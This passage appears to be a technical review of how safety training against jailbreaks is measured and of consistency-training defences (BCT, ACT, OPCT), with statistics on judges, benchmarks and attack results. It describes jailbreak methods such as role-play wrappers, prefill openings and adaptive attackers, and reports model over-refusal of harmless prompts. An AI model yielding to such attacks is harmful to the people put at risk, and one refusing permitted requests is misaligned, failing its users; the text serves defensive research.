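4. **Ordinary tasks** show whether training damaged the rest of the model's work.

The first two tests are most informative when they use the same underlying requests. If a model declines 95 of 100 plain requests but only 75 of their disguised versions, then the rewording caused it to stop declining at least 20 of them. If the two sets were unrelated, the gap could instead come from a difference in subject matter. A developer should run all four tests both before and after safety training.

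How the model generates answers also affects the result. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and Bianchi and colleagues used settings close to that. Each prompt then gets one answer, so a harmful answer that the model would give one time in five when sampled may never appear in the test, though users could get it by asking again. Five random samples would include such an answer about two thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67), so it is worth drawing several answers per prompt at the settings the product will use.

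### What the main sets contain

| Set | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| I-MaliciousInstructions | 100 requests for help with crime, discrimination and other harm, written by GPT-3 and edited by hand | Plain harmful prompts |
| I-CoNa | 178 instructions to write or justify hate speech, adapted from a collection annotated by experts | Plain hateful prompts |
| AdvBench | 520 short harmful instructions | Plain prompts, or goals for an attack |
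| HarmBench | Several kinds of harmful request, which researchers can combine with different attacks | Plain or reworded prompts |
| WildGuardTest | Harmful and harmless prompts, some plain and some disguised, with human labels | Testing safety classifiers; also used to test models |
| ClearHarm | Requests with no plausible innocent purpose | Unambiguously harmful prompts |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts with alarming words or topics, and 200 harmful ones | Over-refusal |
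| OKTest | 300 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones | Over-refusal |
| OR-Bench | A large machine-written collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, plus 655 toxic prompts | Over-refusal and plain harmful prompts |

Some "harmful" sets include prompts that a good assistant should answer. Bianchi and colleagues built Q-Harm from 100 questions in Anthropic's data and noted that a few are not clearly harmful, such as "Why does Breaking Bad suck?" If five were like that, a judge that counted every answered prompt as a failure would give a perfectly behaved model an ASR of 5%. ClearHarm avoids this problem but leaves out borderline requests, which are often the hardest to handle.

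Bianchi and colleagues' I-PhysicalSafety set pairs each unsafe instruction with a safe counterpart, which helps to separate compliance with unsafe requests from refusal of safe ones. For example, one unsafe instruction is to explain why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution, and its safe counterpart is to explain why riding a bike does. A model that refuses both has not learned to tell the safe instruction from the unsafe one.

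Test sets with similar names can also be confused. Lu and colleagues tested TA-SFT on 518 prompts from I-MaliciousInstructions, I-CoNa, I-Controversial and HarmfulQ. The first three have 100, 178 and 40 prompts in Bianchi and colleagues' version, which leaves 200 for HarmfulQ. But Q-Harm, which Bianchi and colleagues once called Harmful-Q, has 100. Published results should therefore give each set's size and source as well as its name.

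### Test prompts that have appeared in training

A test prompt loses much of its value once a model has trained on it. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) trained two chat models on 300 AdvBench prompts paired with refusals and tested them on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. It states that none of the test prompts resembles its training prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* built its jailbreak training data from HarmBench, so HarmBench is not an independent test of those models. A fair comparison of the two methods would require a test set that neither used for training.

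Searching for identical text can miss this overlap. Bianchi and colleagues' rewritten instructions ask for the same things as the original questions in different words. A developer can compare representations of the training and test prompts by cosine similarity and read the closest pairs. Newer sets often borrow from older ones, so sets with different names may share prompts.

Pre-training data is harder to check. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and a newer base model may have been trained on its prompts, perhaps alongside refusals from other models. Testing the model before and after safety training helps isolate the effect of the new data. A few dozen newly written prompts, kept private by the developer, provide a further check.

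The judge's training data can also overlap with the model's. Bianchi and colleagues trained their harmfulness scorer on some of the same red-team questions that they used for safety training. They expected this not to affect the evaluation because the test prompts came from elsewhere. That is plausible, but comparing the scores with a second judge's gives better evidence than the argument alone.

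### Four judges and their mistakes

Automatic judges can score thousands of answers, but each kind can misclassify a useless or partly harmful answer as safe.

| Judge | Gibberish | Evasion | Partial help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained harmfulness scorer | Gives an unpredictable score, because its training examples were mostly fluent | Often scores it the same as a clear refusal | May give a middling score that disappears in an average |
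| Moderation service | Usually finds nothing to flag | Usually finds nothing to flag | May pass calm, technical instructions |
| Prompted language model | May call it a refusal if it has only two labels | May call it a refusal | May rely too much on an opening apology |
| Human reader | Recognises it, but may have to mark it "safe" on a two-choice form | Depends on the form and instructions | May not know whether technical details would work |

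**Trained scorers** usually predict a number. Bianchi and colleagues trained theirs to minimise the squared difference between its score and the human rating. A scorer trained this way does best by predicting the average rating of similar-looking answers. If people rated one in ten such answers 3 and the rest 0, the ideal scorer would give all of them 0.3. This may be why Lu and colleagues' scorer still gave mostly safe answers an average of about 0.3. Readers can't work out how many answers were harmful from the average alone, because it is 0.3 whether one in ten answers scores 3 and the rest 0, or every answer scores 0.3. Bianchi and colleagues scored harm from 0 to 4, while Lu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5.

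Moderation services detect particular kinds of content. Bianchi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, which returned scores between 0 and 1 for 11 categories, and kept the highest score. A service that is given only the answer can miss harm that depends on the question. For example, the name of a household product looks innocent unless it is read alongside a request for a poison. Bianchi and colleagues point out that using an OpenAI model to write their training answers was another source of bias.

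**Prompted language models** can read the request and the answer together and follow detailed instructions. Kim and Kim had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct explain each verdict, and checked its harmfulness judgements on 60 answers that complied and 60 that refused. Their separate instructions for harmless prompts included a category for "pseudo-compliance", meaning replies that partly refuse or are too cautious to be much use.

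Human ratings agreed with this second set of judgements at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If the judge and the humans each used two labels equally often, they would agree on 50% of the answers by chance, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean they agreed on 90.5%. That is good agreement, but they would still disagree on about one answer in ten, so differences of a few points between two models may depend on how the judge treats borderline answers.

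Human readers are best at noticing that an answer makes no sense, but the form they fill in limits what they can record. In Bianchi and colleagues' blind comparison, readers could say that both answers were good, that both were poor, or that one was better. Their responses show which model they preferred, but not what share of the answers was harmful. The samples that people judge are also small. Bianchi and colleagues judged 44 of 50 answers unsafe, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 94%, before allowing for mistakes in judgement.

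Some studies look for stock phrases instead of using a judge. For I-PhysicalSafety, Bianchi and colleagues counted answers that began with "No" or "I am sorry". This method misses refusals that begin differently and counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. It would work especially badly for Kim and Kim's models, which learned to decline without a stock opening.

A better grading form has at least four labels: clear refusal, safe alternative, harmful help (including partial help), and unusable answer. Gibberish then no longer counts in the model's favour, and a developer can see whether clear refusals rose as harmful answers fell.

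### Correcting for a judge's errors

When harmful answers are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a model gives 500 answers, of which 10 are harmful. The judge catches 9 of these but also flags 3% of the 490 safe ones, or about 15. It flags 24 answers in total, so the measured ASR is 4.8%, while the true rate is 2%. If further training removed all the harmful answers, the measured rate would still be 3%.

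If $s$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the reported rate $q$ and the true rate $p$ are related by

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, $(0.048 - 0.03)/(0.90 - 0.03)$ recovers roughly 2%. The correction depends on accurate values of $s$ and $f$, and estimating them takes more examples than most studies label. Even if a judge made no mistakes on 60 refusals, the 95% confidence upper bound on its true false-alarm rate would be nearly 5%.

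Reading every flagged answer removes the false alarms but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge passed, so a developer should also read a random sample of the passed answers. If the judge passed 5,000 answers and a random sample of 100 are all safe, up to 3% of the 5,000, or about 150, could still be harmful (at 95% confidence). A larger sample, or a second judge of a different kind, would narrow this estimate.

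### What no harmful answers in 518 prompts means

With 1,000 unsafe answers in its TA-SFT training data, LLaMA 7B produced no flagged answers on the 518 test prompts. This doesn't mean that its true rate is zero. If the rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

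$$(1-p)^{518} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/518} \approx 0.0058.$$

So the true rate could be up to about 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. This is a one-sided limit. The usual two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, reaches 0.7%.

The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for each kind of prompt on its own. With no failures, it is 7.2% for the 40 I-Controversial prompts, 3.0% for the 100 malicious instructions and 1.7% for the 178 I-CoNa prompts. Prompts that share much of their wording also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones, because the model is likely to pass or fail them together.

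The calculation also applies only to harmful answers that the moderation service detects. If the service catches half of the harmful answers to these prompts, a limit of 0.58% on flagged answers becomes a limit of 1.2% on harmful ones. If it catches a fifth, the limit is 2.9%.

The figure also doesn't carry over to other prompts. On the 655 toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which cover ten kinds of harm, LLaMA 7B gave one harmful answer and LLaMA 13B gave five. Lu and colleagues then trained both models on 2.5 times as much ordinary and unsafe data, and the counts dropped to zero and two. They describe this as a slight improvement, but changes this small could easily be due to chance. None of these prompts came from an attacker trying to get past these particular models.

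### TA-SFT under attack

Lu and colleagues did run one such attack, based on PAIR, the rewriting method that Shi and colleagues also used. GPT-4o wrote the jailbreak prompts, scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and used the scores to guide each rewrite. Only a score of 10 counted as a success. Lu and colleagues don't say which of their base models they attacked or how many attempts they allowed per request.

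They don't give the number of requests either, but the percentages suggest it. For example, 19.57% is 9 out of 46, and 63.04% is 29 out of 46. Two of the eight results, 60.00% and 73.33%, fit 45 requests better, perhaps because one attack failed to run. With samples this small, the intervals are wide. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, Wilson's 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

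For 29 successes in 46 trials, this gives 62.0% plus or minus 13.4 points, or about 49% to 75%. The table shows the ASRs Lu and colleagues report, with intervals calculated from the counts.

| Safety-related examples | TA-SFT | 95% interval | Safety-Tuned LLaMAs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.57% | 11–33% | 60.00% | 45–73% |
| 500 | 26.09% | 16–40% | 63.04% | 49–75% |
| 300 | 34.78% | 23–49% | 73.33% | 59–84% |
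| 100 | 63.04% | 49–75% | 69.57% | 55–81% |

With 300 or more examples, the intervals don't overlap, so TA-SFT's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 examples, they overlap almost completely. Overlap alone doesn't prove that the two methods are equal, but the calculated difference is also inconclusive, at 6.5 points in favour of TA-SFT with a 95% interval from about 13 points worse to 26 points better.

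Training on only 100 unsafe answers was enough to make harmful answers to plain prompts rare in all four base models. Under attack, however, the model trained on 100 failed more than three times as often as the one trained on 1,000, even though each of the 100 carried a heavier penalty weight. This weakens the case for using so few. Robustness to rewording may depend on having many different examples, but the attack test can't confirm this because the model tested isn't identified.

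The scores also suggest that many "failed" attacks got some help. TA-SFT with 1,000 unsafe answers averaged 6.02. If that average covers the same 46 requests, the 9 successes contributed 90 points, which leaves an average of 5.1 for the 37 failed attacks. With 100 examples, the average for failed attacks is 7.6, and for the models trained on safe answers it is between 6.5 and 7.5. A lower threshold for success would therefore probably raise every ASR and could change the gaps between methods.

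### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

A fixed list gives the model one chance to fail on each prompt. An attacker can try again, and can use the model's last answer to decide what to try next. Suppose each new wording has a 2% chance of working. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64.$$

A model that resists one role-play probably resists similar ones, so real attempts are not independent. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than random guessing. An ASR of 2% on a fixed list therefore does not guarantee that a persistent attacker will fail 98% of the time.

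Fixed lists of jailbreaks also become less useful as tests over time. Once a wording is well known, developers can train against it, and the model may learn to recognise the wording without getting better at recognising the request behind it. To detect this, a developer can divide the attack types, as well as the requests, into one group for training, one for choosing settings, and one that stays unused until the final test. The most useful comparison is between new requests that use familiar attack types and new requests that use unfamiliar ones. If the model resists only the familiar types, it has learned to recognise those attacks rather than the harmful requests behind them.

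In adaptive testing, when the same kind of judge guides the attack and scores the result, the attacker may find safe answers that the judge scores as harmful. If a judge wrongly gives 1% of safe answers the top score for harm and its errors are independent, a set of 20 safe answers will include at least one false success 18% of the time. A person or a second judge that took no part in the attack should therefore check the answers counted as successes.

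The result of an adaptive attack also depends on the attacker's budget, so a test with 20 attempts isn't directly comparable to one with 500. Neither test covers methods that the testers didn't try. The next section gives adaptive attack results for consistency training.

### Putting harm and over-refusal on one plot

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a low ASR means little without the over-refusal rate. Reporting both rates for one checkpoint per method is better, but may still not show which method is best. If method A refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones, while method B refuses 98% and 45%, B may be a worse method, or it may just have trained for longer.

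Plotting several checkpoints from each method, with harmful answers on one axis and refusals of harmless prompts on the other, makes the comparison clearer. The best models lie near zero on both axes. If one method's curve is closer to the origin throughout, that method offers a better trade-off. If the two curves coincide, as those of TA-SFT and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs roughly did, a developer could reach the same balance with either method by stopping training at a different point. The comparison requires testing all checkpoints on the same prompts with the same judge.

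Many studies instead combine the two rates into one score. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* used a harmonic mean to choose between candidate models. If $s$ is the share of harmful prompts that a model handles safely and $h$ is the share of harmless prompts that it answers, the harmonic mean is $2sh/(s+h)$. A model with 99% safety and 20% helpfulness scores 33%, and one with 90% safety and 80% helpfulness scores 85%. An ordinary average, which penalizes imbalance less, would give the first model nearly 60%. The harmonic mean still weights both errors equally, which may be wrong for requests about weapons.

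Other combined scores can be misleading. Kim and Kim report an F1 score that treats answering as the positive result. Recall is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, and precision is the share of its answers that go to harmless prompts. Their model trained on refusals with reasons scored 0.56. A completely unsafe model that answered everything would score higher. Its recall would be 1 and, with 550 harmless prompts and 620 harmful ones, its precision would be 0.47, for an F1 of 0.64. A combined score should therefore always appear with the separate rates. Kim and Kim give those rates too, so this problem doesn't undermine their main findings.

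### Multiple-choice scores and damaged prose

Safety training can also make ordinary answers worse, and multiple-choice tests often fail to show it. Bianchi et al. and Lu et al. both used a standard program that compares the probabilities the model gives to each choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1%, "no" 0.05% and meaningless tokens the rest, the program records "yes" as its choice, even though the model would almost certainly produce nonsense in a real conversation.

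Lu and colleagues' results for KTO show that the two kinds of test can give very different results. Compared with ordinary SFT, KTO lowered LLaMA 7B's score for written answers on AlpacaEval by about 21 points, but its score on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ fell only from 78% to 75%. For Llama-3.1-8B, KTO lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 11 points and slightly raised the BoolQ score.

On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, KTO even seemed to improve LLaMA 7B's score from 77% to 89%. The 89% may be a misprint, since every other PIQA score in the paper is between 75% and 82%. Even without it, a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

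Multiple-choice tests are still a quick way to check for lost knowledge. A developer should also collect written answers of different lengths, have a judge compare them with answers from before safety training, and count empty answers, repeated phrases and replies in the wrong language. Lu and colleagues found replies in the wrong language after they raised the penalty weight in one experiment. A score based on the probabilities of fixed choices would not have detected this problem directly.

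### A minimum report

A published safety result should include at least the following:

- The name, version, source and size of every prompt set, and how the developer checked for overlap with the training data.
- The instructions given to the model, the decoding settings, and the number of answers per prompt.
- The judge and its version, the instructions and threshold it used, whether it saw the request, and its error rates on harmful and safe answers separately.
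- The number of harmful answers, clear refusals, safe alternatives and unusable answers for each set, as well as the percentages.
- A 95% interval for each main rate and for the main differences between methods.
- Over-refusal for the same checkpoint, scored on named sets, and preferably a curve across several checkpoints.
- The quality of written answers to ordinary prompts.
- The attack types that the developer used in training and those held out for testing, with the attacker's feedback, number of attempts and stopping rule.

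A report of TA-SFT's best result under attack might first give the attack success rate, which was 9 of 46 requests (20%; 95% interval 11% to 33%), with GPT-4o as attacker and judge and success defined as a score of 10 out of 10. It should then give the same model's over-refusal rate.

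## Consistency training on reworded requests

A model may refuse to write a tutorial on making and selling counterfeit goods but comply when the same request follows a story about a man who must save his family from poverty. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the request with the story (the wrapped prompt) as it already responds to the request alone (the plain prompt).

Of the three procedures below, BCT trains on a saved answer to the plain prompt, ACT on the activations that the plain prompt produces, and OPCT on scores for the answers that the model currently gives to the wrapped prompt. All three have made models harder to jailbreak, but they usually also made them refuse more harmless requests. In one experiment, BCT also ruined a model's performance on ordinary tasks.

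### BCT: copying the answer to the plain prompt

Chua and colleagues developed bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In October 2025, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applied BCT to jailbreaks. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

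1. They took plain harmful requests from HarmBench and wrapped each one in several ways, such as adding a role-play, adding a prefix or suffix, or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones.
2. They sampled the model's answers to both versions and kept the pairs in which it refused the plain prompt but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the model refused.
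3. They fine-tuned the model for one pass on the wrapped prompts, using its own answers to the plain prompts as targets.

If $p_c$ is the plain prompt, $p_w$ the wrapped one and $\theta_0$ the model's starting weights, the target and the loss are

$$y^* \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid p_c), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid p_w, y^*_{<t}).$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss with a new source of answers. If the developer changes the model's refusal rules, they can sample again to get answers that follow the new rules.

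Because of the filter in step 2, every target is a refusal. Over-refusal is therefore a predictable risk of BCT, as it was for the assistants that Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone. A developer can address this risk by mixing in harmless prompts with helpful answers, but the Google DeepMind researchers chose not to so that they could compare methods in isolation.

### ACT: matching activations

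Activation consistency training (ACT) leaves answers out of the training altogether. It runs the model on both prompts and trains it so that the wrapped prompt produces the same internal activations as the plain one. For token position $t$ and layer $l$, let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be the activations for prompt $p$. The loss is the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_w) - \text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_c)\big)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

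The stop-gradient, sg, treats the plain prompt's activations as constants during training. For example, if the activations at one position are (3, 1) for the wrapped prompt and (1, 2) for the plain one, the squared distance is 5, and training pushes the first vector towards the second. Without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the loss by moving the plain prompt's activations towards the wrapped prompt's, which might weaken the model's refusal of the plain request.

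The average covers all layers but only the tokens in the longest ending the two prompts share. In the counterfeiting example, that ending is the request, since the story before it has no counterpart in the plain prompt. When the researchers tried to match all token positions, training became unstable.

Needing a shared ending also limits ACT. If an attacker rephrases the request inside the story or adds text after it, the prompts may share only the marker that ends every prompt. ACT still reduced the success of jailbreaks that add text at the end, but the researchers say this restriction made it less effective against them. BCT doesn't need any shared text.

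The researchers first tested the idea without training. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and replaced the model's activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time normally, 65% when they replaced activations at a single layer, and 86% when they replaced them at every layer. So a model that matched those activations perfectly would probably lose most, but not all, of the unwanted behaviour.

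### OPCT: scoring the model's current answers

On-policy consistency training (OPCT), introduced in May 2026, uses two copies of the same model. The student, which is being trained, receives the wrapped prompt, while the teacher, whose weights are frozen, receives the plain prompt. "On-policy" means that the current version of the student generates the training answers.

1. The student samples an answer to the wrapped prompt.
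2. The teacher reads the plain prompt followed by the student's answer and assigns a probability to each token that the student chose.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

The score for token $y_t$ is the log-ratio

$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid p_c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid p_w, y_{<t})}.$$

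Suppose the student begins its answer with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which sees only the plain request for a counterfeiting tutorial, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01. The score is log(0.01/0.6), or −4.09, so training makes "Sure" much less likely as a response to the story. If the student had instead sampled "I", to which it gave a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave 0.9, the score would have been +1.50. The negative of this score, averaged over the student's possible choices, is the KL divergence between the two copies' predictions, which training reduces.

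At the first token, BCT would have much the same effect as OPCT, because raising the probability of "I" lowers that of "Sure". The procedures differ more once the student has written "Sure, here is how to". BCT trains the model only at positions along a saved refusal, so it doesn't directly teach the model what to do after a compliant opening. OPCT scores every token the student wrote, including any that follow such an opening.

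Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state this difference as a theorem. Two models can have the same loss on saved refusals even if one always switches to refusing after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions at different positions can vary independently. In a real network, these predictions depend on shared weights, so training on refusals may also help at positions that it never covers directly.

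After a compliant opening, OPCT's guidance is only as good as the teacher's predictions. If the student assigns the next word "make" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.4, the score is just −0.22, because the teacher is also continuing the harmful answer. However, when Akhondzadeh and colleagues examined a harmful answer from a 14-billion-parameter model, they found that the teacher's preferred words often led back to a refusal.

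Other researchers have used the same arrangement against other threats. For example, *Erase the Injected Region* (2026) trains models to ignore instructions hidden in images and other media, with a teacher that receives the media with the instructions removed.

### BCT and ACT on Gemma and Gemini

Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 67.8% of ClearHarm requests that the Google DeepMind researchers had wrapped in jailbreaks. BCT reduced this rate to 2.9% and ACT to 52.2%. On disguised harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, the rate fell from 47.2% to 8.4% with BCT and to 24.0% with ACT.

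The table shows averages for all five models. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate over these two tests (lower is better). The second is the percentage of harmless prompts answered (higher is better), averaged over XSTest and a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts worded like jailbreaks.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | 19 / 82 | 9 / 80 |
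| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | 19 / 85 | 10 / 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 58 / 95 | 27 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 48 / 97 | 15 / 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 38 / 88 | 6 / 76 |

BCT made every model safer than ACT did. It lowered helpfulness by only about 3 to 5 points on the Gemma models, but by much more on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5%. ACT lowered that share to 88.3%. The attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 57.5% before training, 38.1% after ACT and 5.7% after BCT.

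Some of this loss reflects how the researchers chose the final model. They tried several learning rates and picked the version with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on other test sets. Some versions of Gemini trained with BCT lost less helpfulness but also gained less safety, so a developer could choose a different balance.

The figures for harmless prompts are also less certain than those for attacks. They come from only 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 3,108 attacks. On cases chosen to be difficult, the researchers agreed with 91% of their automatic judge's verdicts on harmful answers but only 79% of its verdicts on refusals of harmless prompts. For Gemini after ACT, the 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 94.2%, so the apparent loss of 5.5 points may not be real.

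BCT and ACT seem to change models in different ways. In a sycophancy experiment with Gemma 3 4B, BCT pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. ACT brought the activations together but barely improved the BCT loss. When refusing, Gemini trained with ACT explained more than Gemini trained with BCT and was more likely to stay in the role-play while withholding the harmful details. Training with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone, with 6.6% of attacks succeeding and 75.7% of harmless prompts answered. The researchers suspect that the BCT gradient overwhelmed ACT's, which had a loss weight of only 0.0001.

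### A different ranking in later work

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new variants, one of which matches the model's attention patterns. They trained five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, including two from the Google DeepMind experiment. The attention variant had the largest average gain on jailbreaks, but its lead over ACT was within the margin of error. They recommend methods that match internal computations for wrapped prompts and BCT for problems that develop during a response. This recommendation conflicts with Google DeepMind's finding that BCT worked better than ACT against jailbreaks on every model, so the choice between them probably depends on the attacks, the training settings and the model.

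Gautam and colleagues report one BCT result that is hard to interpret, because one table labels the score as attack success while another gives the same baseline value as a refusal rate. After jailbreak training, Gemma-3-27B's score on 179 ClearHarm prompts went from 0.49 to 0.51, a tiny change either way. They appear to have used the requests without wrappers, whereas Google DeepMind added jailbreaks to them, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier success.

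The methods differed most clearly on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Sure, here's a tutorial", and has the model continue. Gautam and colleagues measured how much the forced opening increased compliance on 50 harmful prompts from outside the training set. For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and zero after BCT. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 36 points before training, 80 after ACT and zero after BCT.

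ACT has almost nothing to match here because the forced words come after the prompt, and a model that reads from left to right computes the same activations for the prompt whatever follows it. BCT can train the model to continue from the forced words with a refusal. This also qualifies the theorem about saved refusals, because a developer can put compliant openings into BCT's training data. The model then practises refusing after those openings, but only the ones the developer thought to include.

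### OPCT under adaptive attack

The paper that introduced OPCT compared it with BCT on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It used 100 HarmBench requests for training and another 100 for testing. Each request had one jailbroken version, a role-play or scenario written by another language model. The training set was therefore about a tenth the size of Google DeepMind's.

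The researchers tested the trained models first on fixed jailbreaks and then with an attacker that learned to defeat each model. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model, and they trained a separate copy against each target by reinforcement learning on 15 of the test requests. The attacker made eight separate attempts at each remaining request, and in each attempt it could revise its prompt up to four times after seeing the target's response and a score. The attack succeeded if any of these prompts, at most 40 per request, drew an answer that a judge scored at least 0.75 out of 1.

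| Attack success rate | Untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive attack | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, adaptive attack | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, adaptive attack | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BCT and OPCT did about equally well against the fixed jailbreaks. These attacks failed nearly two thirds of the time even against the untrained models, so they couldn't reveal much difference between the two methods. The adaptive attacker succeeded on almost every request against the untrained models. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 14 of 83 requests after BCT and on none after OPCT.

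**The OPCT paper reports inconsistent figures for BCT.** The table's adaptive results come from the paper's appendix, where BCT's average defence success is 90.4%. The abstract gives 87%. The results section reports attack success of roughly 12% and 4% on the two Qwen models and an average of 5% over all three models, which implies an average defence success of about 95%. OPCT's defence success is near 99% or above in all three places.

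The discrepancy matters most for Qwen3-8B. If the attacker succeeded on 12% of requests after BCT (10 of 83), the difference from its one success after OPCT is unlikely to be due to chance. If it succeeded on only 4% (about 3 requests), chance could easily explain the difference. OPCT's advantage on Qwen3-4B is clear either way, and there is no difference on gpt-oss-20b.

OPCT's near-zero rates also depend on how well the attacker learned. The attacker's training method compares eight attempts at the same request and reinforces the better ones. If the target refuses all eight, every attempt scores zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. A strong defence can therefore leave the attacker poorly trained. Testing the OPCT model with the attacker trained against the BCT model would help check this.

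The adaptive attacker started from the same family of role-plays and scenarios that the researchers used for training. The results therefore show that OPCT held up better against new versions of a familiar kind of attack. They provide little evidence about attacks that use codes or strings of meaningless characters.

### Lost abilities and extra compute

BCT defended gpt-oss-20b perfectly but badly damaged the model. The table gives the model's scores before training, after BCT and after OPCT. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions about their form, such as a word limit.

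| Model | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

GPQA has four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5%, which suggests that it usually failed to give a usable answer. The researchers also report that the model over-refused much more after BCT than after OPCT. The judge counts both refusals and empty answers as successful defences.

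The cause isn't certain. In their sycophancy experiments, the same researchers saw gpt-oss-20b collapse after training on answers that lacked its usual separate reasoning section, and they removed such answers. Something similar may have happened with the short refusals in the jailbreak data. They also trained gpt-oss-20b with BCT for nine passes, at ten times the learning rate they used for OPCT.

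Google DeepMind used only one pass and saw no comparable collapse. After jailbreak training with BCT, Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7% on MMLU and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4%. Without BCT, they scored 81.4% and 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, so Gemini may have lost about five points if the two tests used the same setup. The collapse is therefore a reason for caution about one way of running BCT, and developers should test the model on ordinary tasks after each pass.

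OPCT also lowered benchmark scores. Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points on MATH-500, nearly as many as with BCT, and about 19 points on GPQA. Qwen3-4B lost 16 points on IFEval.

OPCT also needs more compute than BCT. In BCT, the developer samples the target answers once and then trains on them, while in OPCT the student must generate new answers at every step and the teacher must score them. For Qwen3-4B, OPCT made 18 passes with eight answers per prompt, or about 14,400 answers if all 100 training prompts had a usable jailbreak. BCT made five passes over one saved answer per prompt, or 500 training examples. The gap was smaller for gpt-oss-20b, with about 1,500 answers for OPCT and 900 training examples for BCT.

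The three BCT runs took about 0.3 hours in total and the three OPCT runs about 16, although partly on different hardware. Training the nine adaptive attackers took about 45 hours, so for models of this size, a proper test can take longer than training either defence.

### New attacks in every round

The OPCT researchers used a fixed set of jailbreaks, so their model had less to learn once it resisted them. Akhondzadeh and colleagues developed adversarial self-distillation (ASD), which uses the same student and teacher but searches for new attacks in every round. They ran five kinds of automated attack on 100 harmful requests, kept the prompts that worked, and trained the student only on answers that a judge considered harmful. After each round, the trained student became the next teacher.

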